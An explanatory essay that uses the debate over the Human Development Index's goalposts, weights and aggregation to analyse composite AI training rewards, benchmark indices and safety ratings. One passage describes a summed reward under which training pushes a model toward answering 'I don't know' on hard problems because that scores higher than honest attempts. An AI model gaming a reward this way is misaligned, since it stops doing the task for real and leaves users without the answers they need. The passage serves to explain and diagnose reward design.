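# What the debate over composite indices implies for aggregate AI reward and safety scores

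## What is a composite index, and which AI scores are built like one?

A composite index is one number computed from several measurements. Governments, international bodies and newspapers use such indices to compare things that no single measurement captures, such as poverty, corruption or the quality of universities. One of the best known is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses to rank 193 countries by health, schooling and income. Anyone who builds an index like this has to decide what to measure, how to put years of life and dollars of income on one scale, how much each measurement should count, and how far a good result on one should make up for a poor result on another. Economists have argued over those decisions since the HDI appeared in 1990.

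AI developers face the same decisions. A company that trains a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) often scores each of the model's answers on several qualities and adds the scores into one number, then trains the model to raise that number. A company or outside group that rates a model's safety often averages several tests, or several experts' grades. Both numbers are what economists call composites, so much of the economists' argument applies to them. The main difference is that a training algorithm maximises a reward, whereas people read the HDI.

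### What the HDI was for

In 1990 the usual measure of a country's progress was gross national product (GNP) per head. Mahbub ul Haq, a Pakistani economist and former finance minister, launched UNDP's yearly Human Development Report to move attention from what countries produce to how people live. Haq wanted a single figure because GNP was a single figure. Amartya Sen, the economist whose theory of "capabilities" (what a person is really able to do or be) informed the project, at first thought one number far too crude. Sen later recalled Haq replying that readers would politely admire a large table of social statistics and then go back to using GNP. Haq accepted the crudeness in order to get readers' attention.

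UNDP still publishes the comparison Haq wanted. One column of *Human Development Index and its components*, the main table of the 2025 edition, subtracts each country's HDI rank from its income rank. Guyana and Sri Lanka both have an HDI of 0.776, but Guyana, with an income of $46,959 a head, ranks 54 places lower on the HDI than on income, while Sri Lanka, with $12,616, ranks 22 places higher.

Guyana and Sri Lanka reach 0.776 with different component scores. Guyana's income per head is 3.7 times Sri Lanka's, but its life expectancy is 70.2 years against Sri Lanka's 77.5, and its average adult has had 8.7 years of school against 10.8. A country's full list of component scores is its profile, and a reader who sees only 0.776 cannot tell these two very different profiles apart. Every composite index loses information this way, and most of the disputes over the HDI are about whether its builders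 chose the right information to lose.

### The stages of construction

The standard manual is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It has ten steps, from developing a theoretical framework, through filling gaps in the data, to presenting the results. The steps that most directly shape the score are choosing components, normalising them, weighting them, aggregating them and testing the outcome.

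A component is one of the measurements combined in an index. The HDI uses four indicators to represent three dimensions: health, knowledge and standard of living. The indicator for health is life expectancy at birth. The indicators for knowledge are expected years of schooling for children starting school now and mean years of schooling completed by people aged 25 and over. The indicator for standard of living is gross national income (GNI) per head, adjusted for price differences between countries.

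What a builder leaves out matters as much. The HDI uses national averages, so it doesn't reflect how unequally health, schooling and income are distributed within a country. UNDP publishes a separate version that adjusts for inequality. In the worked example in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), the adjustment lowers Nepal's score from 0.622 to 0.437. Missing data can also keep a country out of the index. Monaco has no HDI because the 2025 table has no figure for its mean schooling or income, though it does list a life expectancy of 86.4 years and 21.7 expected years of schooling.

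Normalisation puts components measured in different units on a common scale. UNDP does it with goalposts, a fixed lowest and highest value for each component:

normalised component = (actual value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

A country scores 0 at the lower goalpost and 1 at the upper one. UNDP calls the lower goalposts "natural zeros" and the upper ones "aspirational targets", and gives a reason for each.

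| Component | Lowest | Highest | UNDP's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 20 years | 85 years | No country in the 20th century fell below 20; 85 is a realistic aspiration for many |
| Expected schooling | 0 years | 18 years | A society can subsist without formal education; 18 years corresponds to a master's degree in most countries |
| Mean schooling | 0 years | 15 years | The same zero; 15 is the projected maximum for 2025 |
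| Income per head | $100 | $75,000 | The poorest economies produce much that official data miss; income above the ceiling should not raise the score |

One of these reasons is based on historical records, another on a projection, and the reason for the income ceiling on a judgement about what the index should reward. Nine countries had incomes above that ceiling in 2023. Norway's was $112,710, and the last $37,710 did not count towards its score.

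UNDP also takes the logarithm of income before applying the formula. It argues that each extra dollar expands what people can do by less than the one before. Equal ratios count equally on a logarithmic scale, so doubling income adds about 0.105 to the income component whether a country starts from $1,000 or $30,000.

The next decision is each component's nominal weight, which is the number the formula multiplies it by or, in a geometric mean, the power the formula raises it to. The HDI gives health, education and income a third each, and splits education's third equally between the two schooling figures.

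An aggregation rule then turns the normalised components into one number. The HDI uses two rules. Inside education UNDP takes the arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, under which a gain on one schooling figure makes up in full for an equal loss on the other. Economists call this perfect substitutability. UNDP defends it here on the ground that many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are eager to get every child into school. Across the three dimensions it takes the geometric mean, the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, which replaced the arithmetic mean in 2010 and gives less credit to a lopsided profile:

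HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

### Iceland's score, step by step

Iceland came first in the 2025 edition, which uses data for 2023. It had a life expectancy of 82.7 years, expected schooling of 18.9 years, mean schooling of 13.9 years and income of $69,117 per person. Its expected schooling is above the upper goalpost, so it counts as 18 years.

| Part | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
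| Health | (82.7 − 20) / (85 − 20) | 0.965 |
| Expected schooling | 18 / 18 | 1.000 |
| Mean schooling | 13.9 / 15 | 0.927 |
| Education | average of 1.000 and 0.927 | 0.963 |
| Income | (ln 69,117 − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100) | 0.988 |
| HDI | (0.965 × 0.963 × 0.988)^(1/3) | 0.972 |

That is the published figure. The last stage of constructing an index is testing it through sensitivity analysis, which means recomputing a score under other defensible choices to see which of them drive the result. If UNDP had not capped expected schooling, Iceland's education component would be 0.988 and its HDI 0.980. If UNDP had kept the cap but used the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean, Iceland would still score 0.972, because the two means are almost the same when the three components are nearly equal, as Iceland's are.

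Benin, UNDP's worked example, is more sensitive to the choice of mean. Its components are 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. The geometric mean gives the official 0.515, and the arithmetic mean would give 0.525. The difference of 0.010 is small on a scale from 0 to 1, but the global HDI used to take about two years to rise that much.

UNDP released a new edition on 1 December 2026, and the HDI method appears unchanged. The web page that presents UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) introduces two new measures, a Nature Relationship Index and a pilot Planetary Hazards Index, but mentions no change to the HDI. UNDP's earlier preview, *Towards Peace with Nature*, does not list one either. Applying the 2025 formula to newly reported inputs is a more direct check. For India, Open Magazine's *What Does India's New HDI Status Mean?* (2026) gives a life expectancy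 of 72.5 years, 13 expected and 7.3 mean years of schooling, and an income of $10,332. The 2025 formula gives a score of 0.699 for these inputs. The published score is 0.700, and rounding of the inputs can explain the difference.

Estonia does not fit so well. Daily Baltic's *Estonia holds 37th place in UN human development ranking* (2026) lists inputs that give 0.901 under the 2025 formula, but the published score is 0.904, and rounding cannot explain a gap that large. One wrong figure in the article could explain it, since expected schooling of 15.6 years instead of the reported 15.3 would give 0.904. A revised goalpost could also explain the gap, but it would probably have changed India's score too, so a reporting error seems more likely. Two countries are weak evidence either way. The article also places Estonia last among 37 countries in an "ultra-high" category, which is not one of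 the four categories in the 2025 notes. UNDP may have changed how it groups countries, which would not affect the scores. The formula and goalposts given here are from the 2025 edition.

### A training reward in the same notation

Write I₁, I₂ and so on for the normalised components of any composite, and w₁, w₂ and so on for their nominal weights. The HDI multiplies its components together. The commonest alternative adds them:

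total = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₙIₙ

A summed training reward has exactly this form. A reward is the number that training pushes a model to increase. In reinforcement learning, the procedure that does this, the model typically receives a question and writes several answers. A program, or a second model trained for the purpose, scores each answer. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. The process repeats over many thousands of answers.

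Developers seldom care about one quality alone. Someone training a model on mathematics problems may want the final answer to be right, the working to follow a set layout so that software can read it, the whole to be short because long answers cost money, and the content to be harmless. Each wish becomes a component. Take an invented but ordinary case:

- I₁, correctness, is 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and 0 if not.
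- I₂, format, is 1 if the layout is as required and 0 if not.
- I₃, length, falls in a straight line from 1 for an empty answer to 0 at 2,000 words.
- I₄, safety, is a score between 0 and 1 from a separate model that looks for harmful content.

The developer sets the weights at 1.0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the reward is 1.0 × I₁ + 0.2 × I₂ + 0.3 × I₃ + 0.5 × I₄. Three possible answers to the same problem score like this:

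| Answer | Correctness | Format | Length | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 words | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.80 |
| Wrong, 1,000 words | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| "I don't know", correctly laid out | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

This reward is built in the same stages as the HDI. The developer chose four components and left out others, such as whether the working makes sense. The 2,000-word limit is a goalpost, and moving it to 4,000 would change how much an extra hundred words lowers the score. The weights need not add up to 1, because training depends on the differences between answers' scores, not on the level of the total. The aggregation rule is a plain sum, so brevity and harmlessness can make up for a wrong answer at a fixed rate.

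### A safety score in the same notation

A safety score is usually additive too, most often with equal weights. It applies to a whole model or company. The components may be test results, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses, the share of attempts to trick it that fail, and the share of factual questions it answers truthfully. They may also be expert judgements. For the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asks specialists to grade AI companies in several areas and then averages the grades.

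Suppose model A scores 0.95, 0.60 and 0.85 on the three tests just listed, and model B scores 0.80 on each. With equal weights both average 0.80, but a buyer would want to know that two in every five attempts to trick model A succeed. Under the HDI's geometric mean, model A would drop to 0.785 and model B would stay at 0.80. Neither rule is correct in itself, but a builder who picks the average is still deciding how much good behaviour elsewhere makes up for being easy to trick.

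The three composites compare as follows.

| | HDI | Summed training reward | Averaged safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a score | A country in a given year | One answer | A model or company |
| Components | Health, education, income | Correctness, format, length, safety | Test results or expert grades |
| Common scale | Fixed goalposts, logarithm for income | Varies; often 0 to 1 for each part | Percentages or grade points |
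| Weights | A third for each dimension | Set by the developer | Usually equal |
| Aggregation rule | Geometric mean | Sum | Arithmetic mean |
| What happens to the total | People read it | An algorithm maximises it | People read it, and developers may select by it |

### An index that people read and a number that an algorithm maximises

The HDI has its effect by influencing the people who read it. India's new score of 0.700 is the lowest that counts as "high human development", and Open Magazine reported it as a milestone after nearly two decades in the medium category. Scoring 0.700 instead of 0.699 changes the label but nothing about life in India. Journalists wrote about the new label, and some, including Open Magazine's, also discussed inequality and the position of women, which the score leaves out. This is roughly what Haq hoped for. If the formula has a flaw, it does harm by misleading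 someone, and a suspicious reader can check the components.

Governments sometimes try to climb rankings, but they have few ways to raise their HDI quickly. Mean schooling covers everyone aged 25 and over, so a school reform takes decades to affect the figure fully. UNDP reports that the global HDI rose by 0.001 in 2025, and by about 0.005 a year before 2020. Unless it misreports its data, a country has to lengthen lives, teach people or raise incomes to improve its score. It gets only one new score a year, so its government cannot test thousands of policies to find the one the formula happens to favour.

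Training does something close to that. In the mathematics example, an honest 1,000-word attempt at a hard problem earns 0.80 when it fails and 1.80 when it succeeds. If the model solves the problem with probability p, the attempt earns 0.80 + p on average, while saying "I don't know" always earns 1.00. Giving up therefore scores higher on any problem that the model solves less than one time in five, and training will move the model towards giving up. This follows from the weights on length and safety, but the developer never decided on it, and a person comparing the three answers might well have objected. The algorithm uses only the totals, so it reinforces what the formula rewards by accident just as strongly as what the developer meant to reward.

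It will do this even if no one looks at the total. Engineers usually watch a chart of the average reward during training, but the process does not depend on their watching. A steady rise in the average also doesn't show whether the model is getting better at mathematics or quicker to give up.

AI composites also differ from country indices in that their builders can try out alternative choices with far less work, because an AI developer can recompute the components at will. UNDP relies on censuses, household surveys and national accounts that other bodies collect, some of them years apart. Where a country lacks a recent income figure, UNDP extends the last one with estimated growth rates. If an AI model's answers are still on file, a program can rescore them under different weights the same afternoon. The developer can also add a test, drop one or change the length limit, then rerun the evaluation.

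The same freedom leaves many AI scores without the fixed goalposts that the HDI has. UNDP uses the same goalposts for every country in an edition, so Iceland's 0.965 for health does not depend on how Norway is doing. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used training method, instead scores each answer against the other answers to the same prompt, so the standard shifts with every batch.

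Safety scores fall between the two cases. Customers, journalists and regulators read them much as they read the HDI. But a developer who trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the highest safety average is also optimising for that average on a small scale. Part of that version's lead will come from whatever the tests happen to favour.

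## How does the choice of scale change the result?

The choice of scale determines how much one more year of life or one more dollar of income adds to the total, even before anyone sets the weights.

### Five scales for one set of figures

The OECD handbook applies the usual methods to one dataset, the average years of schooling of people aged 15 and over in 23 countries. The figures range from 7.1 years in Singapore and Slovenia to 12.0 in the United States, with a mean of 9.6 and a standard deviation (a measure of how far values typically lie from the mean) of about 1.6.

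| Method | Formula for a value x | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max with fixed goalposts | (x − L) / (H − L), with L and H set in advance | Relative size of gaps; the level, measured against L and H | Differences beyond the goalposts, if the builder caps the score |
| Min-max over the sample | (x − sample lowest) / (sample highest − sample lowest) | Relative size of gaps | The level, and how wide the original range was |
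| z-score | (x − mean) / standard deviation | Relative size of gaps | The level, and how spread out the values were |
| Percentile rank | rank from the bottom / number of units × 100 | Order | The size of every gap |
| Logarithm, usually before a min-max | ln x | Order and ratios | The equal value of equal differences |

The next table applies all five scaling methods to six of the countries. The fixed goalposts are those of the HDI, 0 and 15 years. The last column gives the min-max scores over the sample after taking logarithms.

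| Country | Years | Fixed goalposts | Sample min-max | z-score | Percentile | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12.0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.52 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Israel | 9.6 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 61 | 0.57 |
| United Kingdom | 9.4 | 0.63 | 0.47 | −0.12 | 39 | 0.53 |
| Austria | 8.4 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.76 | 26 | 0.32 |
| France | 7.9 | 0.53 | 0.16 | −1.08 | 22 | 0.20 |
| Singapore | 7.1 | 0.47 | 0.00 | −1.58 | 4 | 0.00 |

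No method changes the order of the countries on schooling alone, but the choice of method matters once schooling is combined with other components. A year of school adds 0.067 to the schooling score when the scale uses fixed goalposts (1/15) and 0.204 when it uses the sample's own extremes (1/4.9). Switching schooling from the first scale to the second while leaving health alone would about triple the effect of a year of school on the total, even with the same nominal weights.

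Percentile ranks distort the gaps between countries. Austria's half-year lead over France becomes 4 points, while Israel's lead of a fifth of a year over the United Kingdom becomes 22, because several countries fall between those two. Sorting the percentiles into bands loses more information. In the handbook's example, Finland (10.0 years) and Sweden (11.4) both get 60 out of 100, while Canada (11.6) gets 80.

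Ranks have the advantage of resisting outliers. Suppose a country with 2 years of schooling joined the sample. France's percentile would rise only from 22 to 25, but its min-max score would jump from 0.16 to 0.59. Z-scores, which GRPO also calculates among the answers to one prompt, have no upper or lower limit, so an extreme result on one component can dominate the total. The OECD handbook suggests correcting for this when combining the components, for example by leaving out the best and worst component scores. The compilers of the Environmental Sustainability Index dealt with outliers before normalising, by setting the top and bottom 2.5% of values to the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles.

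Some index builders divide every value by the highest value, which is safe only if zero on the scale means "none". The handbook gives an example that combines temperature and humidity for two countries over two years. One country's composite rises slightly from the first year to the second when temperature is in Celsius, but falls when the same temperatures are in Fahrenheit. The same problem arises with Elo ratings, which rank AI models by head-to-head comparisons and have no natural zero. A model rated 1,000 has 83% of the score of one rated 1,200. Adding 500 to both ratings raises that figure to 88%, although it doesn't change which model would be expected to win.

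### Observed and fixed bounds in the HDI

In its first reports, UNDP set its bounds largely from the values observed across countries. A country could therefore improve and still receive a lower score. If observed life expectancy runs from 40 to 78 years, a country at 60 scores 0.526. If that country gains a year while the leader gains two, its score falls to 0.525.

*The human development index*, Sagar and Najam's (1998) critical review of the index's first eight years, reports that UNDP fixed the goalposts in 1994 to make scores comparable over time. The OECD handbook describes two compromises. A builder can keep the lowest and highest values of a starting year, but later scores may then exceed 1. Or the builder can use the lowest and highest values across all years, which keeps every score between 0 and 1 but may require recalculating all earlier scores when new data arrive.

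Fixed goalposts need a justification from outside the sample, and people can disagree about it. The lower goalpost for life expectancy was 25 years in 1997 and is now 20. Benin's life expectancy of 60.8 years scores 0.628 on the current scale and would score 0.597 on the old one, a difference of 0.031, compared with 0.003 for Iceland. The choice of lower goalpost therefore matters most for the countries with the shortest lives, even though no country comes near it. The upper goalpost of 85 is meant to be aspirational, but UNDP notes that Hong Kong passed it in 2019, 2021 and 2023.

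### Income: the logarithm and the ceiling

Sagar and Najam accept that each extra dollar may do less than the one before, which is UNDP's reason for taking the logarithm of income, but they object to how steeply UNDP discounted high incomes in the 1990s.

The 1990 report used a logarithm but gave no credit for income above a poverty line averaged over several industrialised countries. From 1991 UNDP counted income in full up to a threshold and discounted the rest more and more heavily. In the 1997 report the threshold was the world average, $5,835. For incomes up to twice the threshold, UNDP added only twice the square root of the excess to the threshold. Mexico's income of $7,384 was $1,549 over the threshold, which added just under $79, so its adjusted income was $5,913. UNDP's adjustment reduced Switzerland's income from $24,967 to $6,098. Mexico scored 0.96 for standard of living and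 Switzerland 0.99, although Swiss income was more than three times Mexican income.

Sagar and Najam called this absurd. They pointed out that the official US poverty line, $7,108, was above the threshold, so UNDP was treating some of the money an American needed to escape poverty as nearly worthless. They also argued that higher incomes buy choices, such as a house away from polluted city air.

The formula was meant to make each extra dollar count for less than the one before it. Trabold-Nübler, an earlier critic whom they cite, had noticed that an extra dollar sometimes counted for more where one income band met the next. At the $11,670 boundary, twice the threshold, the last dollar below added about one cent to adjusted income, while the first dollar above added three dollars.

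Sagar and Najam proposed using one logarithm for the whole income range. With their bounds of $300 and $35,500, Switzerland scores 0.93 and Mexico 0.67, which seems a much fairer picture. UNDP's current formula also applies a single logarithm, up to its ceiling of $75,000.

The ceiling is a separate decision. Without it, Norway's income of $112,710 would score 1.06 instead of 1. With it, Norway's HDI would stay the same if its income doubled or fell by a third. Brunei, Denmark, Ireland, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Qatar, Singapore and Switzerland are also above the ceiling, so only health and schooling determine the order of these nine countries, as UNDP intends.

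### Benchmarks with no room at the top

A benchmark on which the leading models score near 100% also has a ceiling, though usually nobody chose it. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested 18 models for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Four tied for first place on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, each solving 161 (98.2%). On GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks that need web browsing and other tools, the same four scored between 8.5% and 61.2%.

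UNDP knows Norway's income and could lift the cap at any time. HumanEval, however, has no problems hard enough to separate its four leaders, so rescaling the scores cannot recover differences that the benchmark never measured.

The argument for the logarithm doesn't automatically carry over to AI scores either, because gains near the top matter less for income but can matter more for reliability. If an agent has to get 50 steps right in a row, and errors are independent, raising its success rate per step from 98% to 99% raises its chance of finishing from 36% to 61%. Going from 50% to 51% leaves that chance at practically zero. For single requests, the plain percentage may be the right scale. Among a million attempts to extract harmful help, each percentage point of extra resistance stops 10,000, whether the model started at 50% or 98%. The builder therefore has to decide which kind of use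 the score is meant to measure.

### How a two-point spread fills the whole scale

To calculate a capability score, the Shanghai laboratory first rescales each benchmark by min-max over the sample, so that the worst model tested gets 0 and the best gets 1. It then averages the general benchmarks (coding, reasoning, mathematics and so on), separately averages the benchmarks specific to one area of risk, and gives each average half the weight. Cybersecurity has four specific benchmarks and the table of general results has eleven, so each specific benchmark counts for 12.5% of the score and each general one for about 4.5%.

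An invented example shows how the first step can change the result. Three models take two equally weighted tests, and their scores are within two points of each other on test X but far apart on test Y.

| Model | Test X | Test Y | Plain average | X rescaled | Y rescaled | Rescaled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 40 | 69.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| B | 98 | 50 | 74.0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
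| C | 97 | 90 | 93.5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Model C is 50 points better than model A on test Y and 2 points worse on test X, yet their averages are equal after min-max rescaling. Model B drops from second place to last. The 2-point difference on X may also be luck. If twenty models all had a true success rate of 98%, their best and worst scores on a 500-question test would typically differ by about two points by chance. Min-max rescaling would stretch that noise from 0 to 1 and give it the same weight as a real difference.

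None of the spreads in the laboratory's general results is that narrow, but they differ enough to matter. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as "write four paragraphs", run from 73.0 to 92.2. Scores on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, run from 6.7 to 86.7. After rescaling, one point on IFEval is worth about four on AIME. That reverses the order of two well-known models if these two tests alone make up the average:

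| Model | IFEval | AIME 2024 | Plain average | Rescaled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4 | 86.7 | 85.1 | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.2 | 60.0 | 76.1 | 0.83 |

The rescaled order is defensible. A point may be harder to gain where models score close together. IFEval also has about 500 prompts while AIME has 30 problems, so Claude's lead on IFEval comes from about 44 prompts and DeepSeek's lead on AIME from only 8 problems. But the width of each range depends on which models the laboratory happened to include, not on how much instruction-following or mathematics should count.

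The zero point also depends on which models happen to be included. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, has the lowest score, alone or tied, on ten of the eleven general benchmarks, so a rescaled 0 mostly means "as good as Llama 3.1 8B". The model scores 25.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-choice science questions, which is about what guessing would give. It scores 48.0% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten choices and guessing would give about 10%. Min-max rescaling turns both scores into 0, although the first shows no detectable knowledge and the second shows a good deal. Fixed goalposts running from the guessing rate to 100% would give 0.00 and 0.42. Leaving Llama 3.1 8B out would also change the other models' rescaled scores, and such changes can reverse the order of two of them.

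Sample min-max is easier to justify when the measurements have no common unit. *TML-Bench* (2026), a leaderboard for AI agents that build prediction models from tables of data, includes competitions scored by size of error, which has no natural maximum. It reverses the sign of those scores so that higher is better, then gives the best agent in each setting 1 and the worst 0. But most AI benchmarks already report percentages, and the OECD handbook warns that rescaling indicators that share a standard can lose information the percentages conveyed.

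Min-max scaling hides how well a model performs in absolute terms, which is a serious loss for a safety score. Suppose five models resist 20%, 22%, 25%, 28% and 30% of attacks. Min-max gives the last model a perfect score of 1, even though 70% of attacks succeed against it. When the Shanghai laboratory rates the risks themselves, it uses a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk, so a model doesn't get a better rating because its competitors are worse.

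### Reference points that move

Several AI evaluators now use something closer to UNDP's goalposts. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index of language-model ability published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. One component is an Elo rating for office work. The company subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1, so a rating of 1,000 gives 0.25 regardless of which other models are in the sample. The company reserves the right to change these numbers as models improve.

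The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rescales each test between a lower and an upper reference score and does not cap the results. With references of 40 and 80, a model scoring 90 gets 1.25, so its lead stays visible, unlike Norway's. But Beam's developers raised the upper reference as stronger models appeared. If that reference rose from 80 to 90, the same model would get 1.00, and a model scoring 60 would drop from 0.50 to 0.40. The report therefore warns that totals are directly comparable only when they use the same set of references.

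*Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which rates benchmarks instead of models, leaves room for higher results on measures with no theoretical maximum by setting the top of the scale at 1.25 times the best result so far. Its developers also tried factors from 1.10 to 1.50, and at least 19 of the top 20 benchmarks stayed in the top 20 each time. This is reassuring, but the factor applies only to open-ended measures, so changing it was unlikely to move the whole ranking much.

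### New components under an old name

When leading models score near the maximum on a test, its users usually replace it with a harder one. The new test separates those models again, but its scores can't be compared with earlier ones.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, describes its Text Capabilities Index in *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. At its launch in late 2025, the index averaged five benchmarks covering coding, systems administration, expert and abstract reasoning, and text adventure games. CAIS later announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its dashboard would track a harder coding test, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages, because models were nearing the ceiling of earlier benchmarks. CAIS did not specify there whether the new test replaced an old one in the text average. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.4% on the new test. If that test replaced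 one on which the model had scored 80%, the swap alone would have lowered its five-test average by 5.7 points.

Artificial Analysis publishes a full history of such changes. In January 2026 it removed three tests from its index, including MMLU-Pro. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reported that the revised index averaged ten benchmarks and that the leading model, GPT-5.2, scored 51. By November, four of those ten remained in revised or harder versions, and the company had dropped or replaced the other six. A score of 51 in November therefore measures different abilities from a 51 in January, although the index has kept its name.

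The cleanest remedy is to run old models on the new tests. Artificial Analysis did this on a small scale in November, when it regraded every model after a correction to one physics benchmark. UNDP cannot go back and collect new data on a 1990 population, but an AI evaluator can retest a 2024 model as long as the model is still available.

Epoch AI, a research group, instead links tests statistically. Its Epoch Capabilities Index places models on one scale of general ability and fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark:

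expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ability − d)))

Here d is the ability at which a model is expected to score 50% on a test, and a is the steepness of the curve. When the curve is steep, models pass quickly from failing the test to saturating it as their ability rises. Models that have taken both an easy and a hard test show how far apart the tests' values of d are, so a 2023 model and a 2026 model can share a scale without having a useful test in common. The method assumes that one general ability accounts for most of the results. If a model is excellent at coding and poor at everything else, its place on the scale will depend on which tests it took.

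## What do weights mean, and who should set them?

A nominal weight sets an exchange rate between components. If two tests each have a weight of 0.5, a model can lose a point on one, gain a point on the other and keep the same total. Many readers instead take equal weights to mean that each test accounts for half of the differences between models' totals. *Step 5*, Kovacic's European Commission training slides for index builders, lists both meanings, trade-off and importance. But *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) found that a component's weight hardly ever matches its influence on the result.

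### Equal weights, unequal influence

Suppose a safety score averages two tests, each marked out of 100. One measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Scores on it vary widely between models, with a standard deviation of 20. The other measures how often a model refuses openly harmful requests. Most models score about the same on it, with a standard deviation of 5. The two tests' scores are uncorrelated.

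The variance of a set of scores is the square of their standard deviation. For uncorrelated components, the variance of a weighted sum is the sum of each squared weight times that component's variance:

variance of the total = 0.5² × 20² + 0.5² × 5² = 100 + 6.25 = 106.25

Jailbreak resistance accounts for 100 of the 106.25, or 94%. Refusals account for the other 6%, although both tests have the same nominal weight.

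The builder could equalise the two tests' influence by weighting jailbreak resistance at 0.2 and refusals at 0.8, since 0.2 × 20 and 0.8 × 5 both equal 4. Converting both tests to z-scores has the same effect. But then a model that loses one point on refusals needs four more points on jailbreak resistance to make up for it. When components have different spreads, no set of weights gives both a one-for-one exchange rate and equal influence.

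If models really differ far more in how easily people can trick them, a good score should show it, so the 94% isn't necessarily a fault. It is a fault if the spread comes from something irrelevant, such as one test having mostly easy questions, or if the builder tells readers that the two tests matter equally.

### When components are correlated

Equal spreads don't guarantee equal influence either. Paruolo and his colleagues show this with the example of a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration. The dean converts all three to z-scores and weights them equally. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and publications are uncorrelated with both. The total then has a squared correlation of 0.23 with publications but 0.66 with teaching. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications.

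An older measure from psychometrics, the effective weight, divides up the variance of the total:

effective weight of component i = covariance of (wᵢIᵢ) with the total / variance of the total

The covariance is large when a component varies a lot and tends to be high when the total is high. In the dean's case the effective weights are about 23% for publications and 39% each for teaching and administration. They always add up to 100%, so they are easy to read as shares. But a component that moves against the others can have a negative effective weight, which makes no sense as a share. Paruolo and colleagues therefore prefer what they call the main effect:

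main effect of component i = variance of the average total at each value of Iᵢ / variance of the total

A component's main effect is the fraction by which the variance of the total would shrink, on average, if every unit had the same value of that component. It is never negative, and it remains valid when the relationship between component and total is curved. When the relationship is a straight line, it equals the squared correlation. Main effects are not shares of the variance, because they need not add up to 1. The dean's three add up to 1.54, because fixing teaching also removes much of the variation in administration.

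An earlier version of the paper, *Ratings and rankings* (2011), gives these results for the 2009 HDI, which still used a weighted arithmetic mean:

| Component | Nominal weight | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Adult literacy | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| School enrolment | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Income per head | 0.33 | 0.84 |

Enrolment had a third of income's weight and nearly the same influence. Correlations between the components were 0.70 to 0.81, so they ranked countries in much the same way, and the paper calls weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". In the 2010 HDI, the weights matched the dimensions' influence much better. Its three dimensions have equal weights, and their main effects were 0.84, 0.87 and 0.90.

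The Sustainable Society Index did worst of the six indices tested. It gives "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world" a weight of two-sevenths each, but holding the first constant would remove about two-thirds of the variance in the index's scores, while holding the second constant would remove less than a tenth. Some of the index's components are negatively correlated, with correlations as low as −0.62, so countries that do well on one tend to do badly on another.

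The natural remedy is to decide how much influence each component should have, then calculate the weights that would produce it. This is possible for the Sustainable Society Index, with weights of 0.16 for use of resources and 0.41 for sustainable world. For the other four indices the researchers tried, including the 2009 HDI, the only solution had at least one negative weight. A country or university would then lose points for improving on that component, which no index builder could defend.

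These results matter most to someone comparing countries. A government deciding what to improve needs to know how much a gain in one component adds to the index compared with the same gain in another. Under the 2009 formula, a gain in the enrolment component added a third as much as an equal gain in the income component, whatever the correlations. Weights can mislead AI developers in a similar way, because a reward cannot steer training if all of a model's answers score the same on it, however large its weight.

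### A rating of twelve safety frameworks

Several AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify and control catastrophic risks from their models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, rated twelve of them for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

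The last column of this table applies the covariance formula to the published group scores.

| Group | Criteria | Nominal weight | Average weight per criterion | Range of scores | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 9 | 25% | 2.8% | 7–32% | 20% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 15 | 25% | 1.7% | 5–28% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | 21 | 25% | 1.2% | 5–41% | 31% |
| Risk governance | 20 | 25% | 1.3% | 7–49% | 32% |

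Treatment and governance together account for 63% of the variation in the totals, although their combined nominal weight is 50%, mainly because companies' scores differ more in these two groups. No company scored above 28% on risk analysis, so that group contributed less to the differences between companies' totals.

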